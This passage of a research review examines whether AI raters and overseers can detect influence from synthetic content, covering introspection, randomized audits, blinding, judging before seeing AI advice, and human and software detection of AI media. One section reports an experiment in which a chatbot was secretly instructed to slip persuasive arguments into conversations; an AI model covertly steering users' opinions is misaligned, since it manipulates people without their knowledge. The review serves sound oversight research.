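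Evidence for this view comes from *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013), which repeated the choice blindness experiment with photographs of faces. In some trials, the experimenter handed back the photograph face down and interviewed the participant about the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what she had seen, heard and felt, and steered her away from justifications and general beliefs about herself. Participants noticed the swap in 80% of the trials with an interview, but without one they missed most swaps, as in the original experiment.

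This shows that people can exceed the original detection rates, but it is weaker evidence that they know their reasons. Someone who has just recalled a face in detail has a better memory to compare with the photograph, and can spot the swap without knowing why she preferred that face. Morris also notes that such interviews often take more than half an hour to cover a single moment, so a rater with hundreds of comparisons could use the method on very few.

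Other evidence is less direct. Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, gave people feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy in a visual task. The match improved, and the improvement carried over to a memory task. But the study measured how well people could judge whether they were right, which is different from knowing what led to their answers. Morris also cites studies in which people accurately reported their automatic attitudes after researchers told them to pay attention to those attitudes. He calls the evidence as a whole "very limited" and notes that training may only make people better at guessing how their minds work.

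Morris suggests a test that would be highly relevant to synthetic content. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, but they typically deny that familiarity had any effect and credit some quality of the thing itself. Researchers could train people to attend to their feelings of familiarity and see whether they then report the effect. They could also include a case where all the exposures come in one unbroken run, which makes the effect disappear. This is hard to guess, so a person who was only applying a theory about familiarity would still report an influence, while one who could observe the process would not.

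### Knowing a criterion and knowing its origin

People who know exactly which criteria they used may still not know where those criteria came from. In an invented example, a rater scores answers from 0 to 10 on accuracy and formatting. Answer A gets 8 for accuracy and 4 for formatting, and answer B gets 6 and 9. Between January and June she reads a lot of neatly formatted AI prose, which doubles the weight she gives to formatting.

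| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on formatting | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 | A |
| June | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 | B |

If the formatting weight is w and the accuracy weight is 1 − w, A scores 8 − 4w and B scores 6 + 3w, so she switches from A to B once w passes 2/7, or about 0.29. Asked in June how she decided, she says that accuracy counted for 60% and formatting for 40%. Her report is exactly right, so she would get a perfect score in Morris and colleagues' experiment. A second rater might have the same weights because she spent ten years editing instruction manuals. The two would give identical reports, so checking the reports against their choices could not show which rater AI prose had influenced.

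Synthetic content could also change her choice while leaving her weights the same. Suppose she still has her January weights, but a false claim in B sounds familiar because she read it in an AI-written article, and she gives B 7 for accuracy instead of 6. B now scores 7.4 and beats A. She reports truthfully that accuracy counted for 80%, but she overestimated B's accuracy. The experiments on homes could not produce this kind of error, because the table listed the size of each home.

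Evidence on whether people notice outside influences is less encouraging than the evidence on weights. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, put 727 people through tasks that induced 11 well-known biases, including anchoring, and asked whether and how each bias had affected them. The reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.3 to 0.45, which means they account for about 9% to 20% of the variation in influence (the correlation squared). Many participants showed almost perfect awareness. But the researchers asked about each bias specifically, and nobody normally asks raters about a particular article they have read.

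### The best reply for defenders

Defenders can answer that introspection was never supposed to reveal the history of a preference. A person can know that she likes dry wine without knowing when or why she began to. *Telling Just What We Know* makes a similar point about the causes of a decision, and the point applies even more clearly to causes from months earlier.

They can add that an overseer often doesn't need to know how a rater's weights came about. If the guidelines say that formatting should count for no more than 20%, the June rater's honest report of 40% is enough to show a problem. It also shows how large the correction should be, which people trying to undo an influence usually have to guess. Returning the weight to 20% restores the choice of A, and nobody has to find out that AI prose caused the change. This reply is strong where a standard exists and raters can state their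 criteria.

This reply works less well for qualities such as warmth, where no guideline sets how much they should count. Whether giving warmth more weight is a mistake may depend on how the rater came to do so. The reply also doesn't cover the case of the familiar false claim, because the rater's mistake there was in how she read the answer, not in how she weighted its qualities.

A developer could ask raters to write down their criteria every month, which would document the rise in the weight on formatting from 0.2 to 0.4. Written records help because people can misremember their earlier opinions, as the students in the busing study did. But the records would not show why the weight rose. New instructions, different questions or a project lead's comments could also have raised it. To separate these causes from the effect of the AI prose, the developer would need comparable raters who did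 the same work without reading that prose.

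## The view that influence should be measured from outside

Some people think that oversight can work even if overseers cannot tell when synthetic content has shaped their judgments. They argue that the content may affect judgments too little to matter, and that where the effect does matter, whoever runs the oversight can measure it and organise the work to limit it.

### How far covert argument moves opinion

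The best evidence that unnoticed influence is small comes from a field experiment on political opinion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some people to a version with a secret instruction to add a sentence or two against the user's own position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs or taxes. The others kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

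Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question could be zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation's effect was 0.36.

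The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw it do so. But this doesn't fully explain why it had a smaller effect than the open conversation. Even among people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's. A passing remark probably persuades less than a sustained argument.

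On a five-point scale, users of the covert version rated the chatbot about 0.12 points higher for bias and about 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them than the control group did. These averages don't show whether any user knew that her opinion had changed.

Another experiment also found no effect on people's choices. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

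These results apply only partly to overseers. Velez and colleagues studied voters rather than raters, and chose a single policy on which few people have firm views. Their covert messages came from one chatbot, whereas a rater may see the same claim on many websites. They also cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so they could not measure how long the effect lasted. Because the control group also used an AI chatbot, they measured the effect of the secret instructions, not the effect of exposure to synthetic content in general.

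Influence can be much larger when an AI's opinion appears next to the item being judged. In the labelling experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested won majority support among workers who saw no suggestions. Among workers who saw the suggestions, 81% to 87% did, depending on the format. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade GPT-4's own labelling, its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1. The workers with suggestions also felt more confident in their labels, so their confidence did not reveal the change. The claim that influence is small is therefore false for at least one of the ways synthetic content reaches overseers, and it needs testing for the others.

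### What random assignment reveals

Suppose 200 raters compare the two answers about insomnia, and 100 of them, chosen at random, first read the AI-written article about the supplement. If 62 of the readers and 50 of the non-readers prefer answer A, the best estimate is that the article raised support for A by 12 percentage points.

In principle, each rater has two possible choices: Y₁, the one she would make after reading the article, and Y₀, the one she would make without it (1 for answer A and 0 for answer B). The article's effect on her is Y₁ − Y₀. She makes only one of these choices, so neither she nor anyone else can observe the difference. But the lottery makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including their tastes and what they read last year. The non-readers therefore show what the readers would have chosen without the article:

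average effect = average Y₁ among readers − average Y₀ among non-readers

Measuring influence from outside works even if every reader sincerely denies that an article affected her. It also gives the direction and approximate size of the influence, which Wilson and Brekke thought a person needs to know before she can correct for it.

The comparison doesn't identify the raters whose choices changed. The article might have won over 12 people, or won over 20 and put off 8. The average is often enough for training data, because a reward model learns from many choices. It helps a manager much less when she must approve or refuse a single payment and wants to know whether the AI's summary swayed her.

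The comparison also measures only the article's influence on the raters, not whether it misled them. If the supplement works, the article improved their judgment. To know whether a shift is harmful, the developer needs a separate standard, such as the verdict of a panel of sleep doctors.

### Auditing raters' conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit of the conditions in which raters work. They suspect that raters under lasting strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. They have no data from raters to support this hypothesis.

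Companies seldom record how strained a rater is, so the proposal relies on indirect signs. An auditor would look at the share of distressing prompts a rater had recently seen, the length of the session and the gaps between judgments, then check whether the rater's preferences shift with these signs after controlling for topic, model version and changes in instructions. The auditor could apply the same method to synthetic content by counting how many AI suggestions or AI-written background pages each rater had seen.

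Such an audit can find a pattern but cannot establish its cause, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. For example, raters who see more AI suggestions may also have harder tasks. The developer could rule out this explanation by choosing at random which raters see the suggestions.

An audit is also more sensitive if it separates affected labels from unaffected ones. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model, if a condition applies to a fraction f of all labels and shifts the preference in those labels by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 15 points, the overall preference moves by only 3 points, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have to detect a much smaller effect.

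Comparisons of this kind have already revealed effects that workers might not report. In the *Bias in the Loop* (2025) experiment, annotators checked AI-written labels. Those who had to correct every label they marked as wrong made fewer corrections and let more errors through, perhaps to save themselves work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that practitioners' assessments moved towards an AI's predictions, and that time pressure strengthened the effect. A developer can record and reduce time pressure whether or not workers notice its influence.

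### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A simple way to limit an AI's influence is to have people record their own judgment before they see its answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people who read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. A supposed AI system gave its assessment either before or after they judged. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen its assessment.

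Much of this advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of them gave the right answer at that step, compared with 34.2% of those who had not judged first, and the difference was not statistically significant. Whoever runs the oversight should therefore keep the first judgment instead of overwriting it with the revised one.

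The benefit lasted longer in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), an experiment in which trainee teachers read classroom scenarios and chose both a teaching plan and a reason for it. When the AI's advice was misleading, the final answers of teachers who had judged first matched the experts' answers 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for teachers who had seen the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, which was not a statistically significant difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss from judging first. Having to choose a reason may have made the teachers more likely to keep their first answers, although Yan did not test this.

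Keeping both answers also shows which people changed their minds. When Yan's participants judged first, 10.3% of their answers went from right to wrong after misleading advice, and 19.5% went from wrong to right after good advice. Some people might have changed their answers on a second look anyway. A developer could estimate how many by asking another group to reconsider without seeing the AI's advice.

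Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, cites one experiment in which judging first made people marginally more accurate and another that found no difference. In its own results, people who judged first relied less on wrong advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) notes that experts who judge first are less likely to use the AI's advice even when the AI is more accurate than they are. Judging first makes most sense where an AI's errors would be serious or where the purpose is to collect human opinions. *PrivacyAlign* further protects such opinions by limiting the AI analysis that raters eventually see to a list of the information in each response, with no verdict on privacy.

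### Blinding and the order of information

Blinding means withholding information that should not affect a judgment. In medical trials, for example, the people who assess patients often don't know who received the treatment. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of whether blinding matters. The most direct evidence came from 83 trials that each allowed a comparison of blinded and unblinded assessment. Unblinded assessors made treatments look better, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92). If blinded assessors found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically put the figure at about 0.69.

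That effect is modest, and Pitre and colleagues had only moderate confidence in it. Blinding probably matters more when an outcome is open to interpretation. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, though this comes from a single analysis with a wide margin of error. When researchers pooled subjective and objective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, or practically no effect. By analogy, blinding should help more when a rater judges which reply is kinder than when an engineer checks whether code passes a test.

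A developer can hide from a reviewer which model wrote an answer, what score an AI gave it and what an earlier reviewer decided. Forensic science shows why hiding the earlier decision matters. Laboratories often have a conclusion checked by a second examiner who already knows what it is. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that this reinforces errors while appearing to confirm the result. In the only firearms study to compare this practice with blind checking, the odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when she did not know the first conclusion. This suggests that many of the agreements in ordinary checking are not independent, though it doesn't prove that blind examiners are more accurate.

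Researchers have also compared forensic examiners' judgments with the examiners' own earlier ones. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study in which fingerprint examiners judged prints they had judged before, this time believing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgments.

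Sometimes an examiner needs the information that could bias her, so a laboratory controls when she sees it. In linear sequential unmasking, she studies the evidence from the crime scene before she sees anything from the suspect. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI adopted a more linear approach partly because of an official finding that circular reasoning had contributed to its misidentification of a man named Mayfield. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that also ranks the remaining information, so that the examiner begins with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

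An engineer reviewing an AI agent's work could follow the same order. She would read the code change, run the tests, and write down her verdict before opening the agent's summary and any AI-generated quality score. The evidence for this sequence is mostly indirect. Studies have repeatedly shown that context biases examiners, but that doesn't establish that unmasking makes their conclusions more accurate.

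### How many judgments an audit needs

Judging first and blinding don't remove the effect of an article a rater read months earlier. To measure that effect, the developer needs two groups and enough judgments to tell a real difference from chance.

Suppose it assigns raters by lottery to read either the article about the supplement or one of the same length on another subject. It mixes the article with other reading so that nobody can guess the purpose. A month later, each rater compares the two insomnia answers once. If about half would choose A without the article, the number of raters needed in each group is roughly

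n = 3.92 / d²

where d is the smallest shift the developer wants to detect, written as a fraction. The 3.92 reflects two common standards, an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no shift (the significance level). Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 390 judgments per group, and detecting a rise from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800. The second shift is a fifth as large and needs 25 times as many judgments. A 1-point shift, like the one that Velez and colleagues estimated for covert argument, would take about 39,200.

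If 195 of 390 raters chose A without the article and 234 of 390 chose it with the article, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17. The developer would know the direction of the influence but not whether to correct for a small effect or a large one.

These numbers assume that the judgments are independent, but raters usually make many comparisons each. A rater who likes long answers will keep choosing them, so her twentieth judgment tells the developer less than a new rater's first. If each rater makes m judgments and the correlation between judgments by the same rater is ρ, the developer has to multiply the required number of judgments by

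1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9.

| Shift to detect | Independent judgments per group | Judgments per group at 20 per rater | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 390 | about 1,130 | 57 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | about 28,400 | 1,421 |

Collecting more judgments from each rater reduces the number of raters needed, but at this correlation the audit needs at least 39 per group for the larger shift and 980 for the smaller one, no matter how many comparisons each makes. The developer can often use fewer raters by having each one judge some subjects she has read about and some she hasn't, so that her general tastes affect both sets equally.

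Raters who share a workplace may also judge alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to 1,000 raters in groups of 200, again with a correlation of 0.1, and find that they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one among RLHF raters.

### When everyone has already been exposed

The most serious objection to measuring influence from outside is that an unexposed comparison group may no longer exist. Suppose AI-written pages have already raised support for the supplement from 50% to 58% among all raters, and one more article raises it to 60%. The audit would find a shift of 2 points and miss the other 8. Ordinary quality checks could miss them too. Developers often test a reward model on human labels that they held back from training, but as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, a bias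 that affects all the raters will be in the test labels as well.

The objection is weaker for specific claims than for general habits. Few English-speaking raters can have avoided AI prose, and its style may have changed what they consider clear or polite. But many will never have read an AI-written page about a particular supplement, so an audit of a claim from such pages can still find people who have not seen it.

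Researchers can make sure that the comparison group has never seen a claim by inventing the claim themselves. They could make up a supplement, have an AI write articles that praise it, and show these to half of the raters, though they would have to tell everyone the truth afterwards. This would show how strongly a new synthetic claim can affect a judgment. It might exaggerate the effect on familiar subjects, where people have other knowledge to draw on, and it could not show how much synthetic content has already influenced people.

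Older records are better suited to finding accumulated influence. A developer could give today's raters comparisons that other people judged before AI text was common. If the preferences differed, synthetic content would be only one possible reason, because raters now work for different companies under different instructions, and tastes change for other reasons too. Matching preferences would be reassuring, but they could also result from two changes that cancelled each other out.

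The remaining option is to compare people with different amounts of exposure. Provenance records and automatic detectors could help count exposures, to the extent that they are accurate. If judgments change steadily as exposure rises, researchers can extrapolate to zero exposure to estimate what people would have chosen without it. But the relationship may not be linear. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the covert chatbot would have an opening to make its argument. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 conversations containing the argument, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, yet the argument had no greater effect on them. This could mean that exposure has little effect, or that most of the effect comes from the first exposure.

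People who choose to use AI heavily differ in other ways from those who don't, so random assignment is the safest way to vary exposure. A developer could pay randomly chosen raters to avoid chatbots and AI search summaries for two months, then compare their judgments with those of the other raters. This would show whether recent exposure matters, but two months may be too short to undo habits that took years to form.

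## Can people recognise synthetic content when they see it?

An overseer who could spot synthetic content would know when to double-check her judgment, and she could record her exposure to it, which outside auditors would need to know. Many researchers have tested whether people can do this by showing them a mix of human-made and AI-made items and asking which is which. Average accuracy is usually between 50% and 70%, and guessing would give 50%. Some people do far better, and accuracy also depends on the medium, the AI system and whether people know to look for synthetic content.

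### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Someone who calls everything synthetic will catch every synthetic item, so researchers need to count two things. A hit is a synthetic item that a person correctly flags, and a false alarm is a human-made item that she flags by mistake. A measure of sensitivity called d' ("d-prime") combines the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0. If a person flags 60% of synthetic items and 40% of human-made ones, the two positions are 0.25 and −0.25, and d', the difference between them, is about 0.5. A d' of 0 means the person cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. A more suspicious person who flagged 80% of synthetic items and 63% of human-made ones would also have a d' of about 0.5, because she would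 catch more synthetic content only by flagging more items of both kinds.

How often a flag is correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are synthetic. Suppose the first person looks at 1,000 items, of which 100 are synthetic. She flags 60 of the synthetic items and 360 of the 900 human-made ones, so only 60 of her 420 flags, or 14%, are correct. If half the items are synthetic, 300 of her 500 flags are correct, or 60%. If 24% are synthetic, which is Visokay and colleagues' estimate of the share of web pages that contain AI text, 32% of her flags would be correct. Most of the experiments below used about as many synthetic items as human-made ones, which makes people's flags look more reliable than they would be on most websites.

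### The average across studies

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%), which does not rule out chance. A second measure, based on odds ratios, implied a detection rate of only 39%. The literature search ended in October 2024, so the results do not cover later AI systems.

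People did even worse in an experiment that imitated browsing a news feed. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2025) had 1,276 people classify images, audio and video as authentic or synthetic, and average accuracy was 51.2%. Participants recognised 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content. Because they also flagged 35% of authentic items as synthetic, d' was only about 0.1. The gap between the two accuracy figures comes mostly from participants' tendency to answer "authentic". People who said they were highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, compared with 51.1% for those who were unfamiliar with it.

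A more recent review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), covers 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026. Ramos calculated 34 estimates of accuracy, and only eight were clearly above 50%.

| Medium | Pooled accuracy in Diel and colleagues (95% interval) | Accuracy in Cooke and colleagues | Estimates clearly above 50% in Ramos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% (38.2% to 83.2%) | 53.7% | 3 of 3 |
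| Video | 57.3% (47.8% to 66.6%) | 50.7% without sound, 54.5% with sound | not covered |
| Images | 53.2% (42.1% to 64.6%) | 49.4% | 3 of 7 |
| Text | 52.0% (37.4% to 65.9%) | not covered | 2 of 24 |

The low count for text partly reflects small samples. Ramos based each interval on the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each had judged. In one study, two raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but with only two raters, this doesn't count as clearly above chance. Still, 17 of the 30 studies themselves reported no convincing evidence that people could do better than guessing.

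Recent publication doesn't guarantee recent AI either. One study from October 2025, discussed below, used text from a model released in May 2024.

### Newer images, voices and videos

The best results for images come from portraits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, analysed the answers of 1,667 adults who judged real photographs and AI versions of the same people. ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 generated the AI versions in July 2025, and according to *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), participants saw them in late 2025 and early 2026. Accuracy averaged 85%, falling from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. Participants showed almost no bias towards answering "real" or "AI".

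This result is far from the 46.6% that Cooke and colleagues found for images of faces. Kim and colleagues point out that their task was unusually clean because participants saw one portrait at a time from a curated set. Participants also had four practice trials with feedback. Accuracy also depends on the image generator. In one study that Ramos reviewed, people identified 63.7% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from a generator called FLUX.1-dev.

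In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated an online listening game from 2021, this time with 1,768 players and 138 voice generators. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in 2021, but they recognised only 64.1% of real recordings, down from 72.7%. These rates lower d', a measure of how well players can tell real from fake, from about 1.2 to 0.9, which suggests that they became worse at this. Müller and Choong conclude instead that people are no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis and have simply become more distrustful of real speech, but greater distrust alone would also have led players to catch more fakes. The 2026 game took some of its real recordings from newer collections, which may have been harder to judge.

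The overall figure also includes many older voice generators. Players caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are the easiest for most people to use. Telling a particular speaker's voice from an AI clone is harder still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook an AI clone for the real speaker 80% of the time.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 US adults in November 2025 on silent video clips of everyday scenes, made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Accuracy was 62.5% and d' averaged 0.66. Participants' average prediction of their own accuracy was almost exactly right, but individuals were often far off (the gap between predicted and actual accuracy had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points). Participants also overestimated their rank in the group by about 13 percentile points.

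How well people recognise synthetic video depends a lot on how it was made. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people recognised 79% of clips that AI tools had animated from a still image but only 43% of those generated from a text description. Reviewers in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) correctly labelled 60.3% of generated crisis footage and wrongly flagged 22.8% of real footage, which gives a d' of about 1.0. Their hit rate was the same as in the worked example, but their false alarm rate was far lower.

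### People who are good at it

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people can learn to recognise AI text. Russell and colleagues began with five annotators, four of whom rarely or never used AI for writing. These four labelled 57% of AI articles and 52% of human ones as AI-generated, which is close to guessing. The fifth edited AI text every day and scored almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds to the fifth, and all of them did well on the same articles, which makes it unlikely that the first expert was just lucky.

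On those articles, the five experts caught an average of 93% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written ones. If a tenth of articles were synthetic, 72% of their flags would be correct, compared with 14% in the worked example. Across 300 articles in five rounds, the experts' majority vote was wrong only once. The experts had no training and no feedback on their answers.

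The experts looked for words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The non-experts took any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than machines, although the human articles contained more errors. The non-experts were nearly as confident as the experts, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale compared with 4.4.

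People who work with language models also did well in other languages. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 such researchers and students, each in a native language. Their accuracy averaged 87.6% across nine languages. They usually saw a human text and an AI text together and chose between them, which is easier than judging one text alone. Accuracy was only about 50% for Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, though a single annotator judged each set. Tweets are short, and models imitate Wikipedia well because it is so common in their training data.

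Ordinary readers can improve too. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024. Participants who were told the right answer after each pair, but not what to look for, were correct 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%), compared with 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%) for those who were not told the answers.

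Feedback also improved people's calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and did worse than chance at that level of confidence. When people with feedback were confident, their confidence was justified. Part of the problem was that people wrongly assumed the easier text to read was the human one, and feedback made them rely on this assumption less.

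The improvement is modest, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier research in which training raised accuracy to only about 55%. Diel and colleagues' pooled accuracy for methods such as feedback and AI assistance was 65.1%, the same as in the Czech experiment. People probably learn more from months of practice with AI writing than from a few minutes of feedback, but Russell and colleagues did not assign people to use AI, so their experts may already have been unusually attentive readers.

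### Newer models, edited text and ordinary reading

Skill at spotting one model's writing may not carry over to the next model. During Russell and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI released o1-pro, which spends longer reasoning before it answers. One expert, who had caught at least 87% of AI articles in every earlier round, caught only 17% of those by o1-pro. When the researchers told o1-pro to write more like a human, this expert caught none. The expert had relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. The other four experts still did well, so the majority vote remained accurate, but an overseer who reads alone can't rely on a vote.

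These results for text concern models from 2024 and early 2025, so they can't show how the same experts would do against models from late 2026. The best automatic detectors still catch nearly all fully AI-written text, so the signs must still be there, which is some indirect reason for optimism. But people may not be able to learn to see them, because a program can use small statistical differences that no reader would notice.

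Editing makes a text's origin harder to judge. Russell and colleagues' experts were still good at recognising AI articles that AI had paraphrased, but AI text may be harder to recognise after a person edits it. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers saw a warning about AI detection and others did not. Judges who compared a warned writer's text with an unwarned writer's picked the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time, a small but statistically significant advantage. When a person writes a draft and a model polishes it, the question of whether the text is human or AI may not have a single right answer.

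Accuracy probably falls most when people are reading as they ordinarily do. Russell and colleagues paid annotators $2 per article to mark suspicious passages and write a paragraph explaining each verdict, but few people read a search result that way. Whether people expect AI might also matter a lot. In a small study of 21 people in Ramos's review, participants identified an AI conversation partner with 85% accuracy when they knew beforehand that they might be talking to a chatbot, and 52% when they did not.

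Raters who judge hundreds of items may become less accurate as they tire. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report in *Can Humans Tell?* that accuracy declined after about 30 news texts. This is weak evidence, because about 98% of the texts were AI-written and the reported numbers conflict. If 1,054 participants each judged at least five texts, they made more than 5,000 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318.

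### The assumption that a person wrote it

People can use their skill at spotting synthetic content only if it occurs to them that an item might be synthetic. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested whether this occurs to people. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email, such as a thank-you note or a job application, and to rate the sender on ten qualities, including sincerity and intelligence. ChatGPT had written all the emails. They told some participants that the sender wrote the message alone, some that AI wrote it, and some that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about AI, as in everyday life.

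| What participants heard | Average impression of the sender (standardised, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| The sender wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI formed practically the same impression as those who believed the sender had written every word. Neither indifference to AI use nor unfamiliarity with it explains this. Impressions fell sharply when participants learned that AI had written the message, and 46% of the sample had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Molnar, in an article for the University of Michigan, reports the same pattern from two experiments, possibly including this one, with more than 1,300 people in all.

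Even a direct reminder produced only mild suspicion. If people who heard "it could be either" averaged the two possible impressions according to how likely they thought each was, the implied probability of AI authorship is

(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.19

or about one in five. This is an inference from their ratings of the sender, not a probability that anyone stated.

Raters who compare chatbot answers know they are reading AI text. But an overseer who reads a colleague's written reasons or an unlabelled web page may assume that a person wrote the text. Her accuracy in a detection test would then overstate how often she notices AI text at work.

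### Provenance records, watermarks and detectors

Software can sometimes establish an item's origin when people cannot. A provenance record, a signed history attached to a file, can show what device or program created the file and how it was edited. Loth and colleagues recommend using C2PA, a standard for these records, rather than relying on readers to detect AI. The signature makes tampering evident, but copying text or taking a screenshot usually loses the record, so a missing record is not evidence that a person made the item.

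A watermark is a pattern that an AI system hides in its output for a program to find later. In text, this can be a slight preference for certain words. The developer has to build the watermark in, and heavy rewriting can weaken it. In October 2025, Cooke and colleagues judged that watermarks, provenance records and automatic detectors were either not robust enough or not yet widespread enough to be effective.

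Since then, text detectors have become very accurate, at least on benchmarks. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested specialised detectors and general-purpose models on 36,427 documents. Pangram's latest detector and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given a simple prompt, each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

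With rates like these, a flag is almost always right, even if only a tenth of texts are synthetic. Detectors are less accurate on real web pages. In the surveys of web content, the lowest hit rate for a Pangram detector on English text was 66%, and the highest false alarm rate was 4.5%. If both applied at once and a tenth of texts were synthetic, about 62% of flags would be correct. That is much better than most people manage, but not reliable enough to justify accusing a colleague.

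Detectors also have trouble with mixed authorship. When a model had written or polished a text based on a person's ideas, the best general-purpose model in Desai and colleagues' comparison identified the AI prose 81% of the time. Their benchmarks count even light AI editing as AI prose, and in one set, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Some apparent misses are therefore disagreements about what should count as synthetic.

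Software is less dependable for other media. Müller and Choong's voice detector was right 94.5% of the time, but only about 84% of the time for voices from one of the newer kinds of generator. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that automatic systems can still detect synthetic speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that progress has been slower for voices than for images and video.

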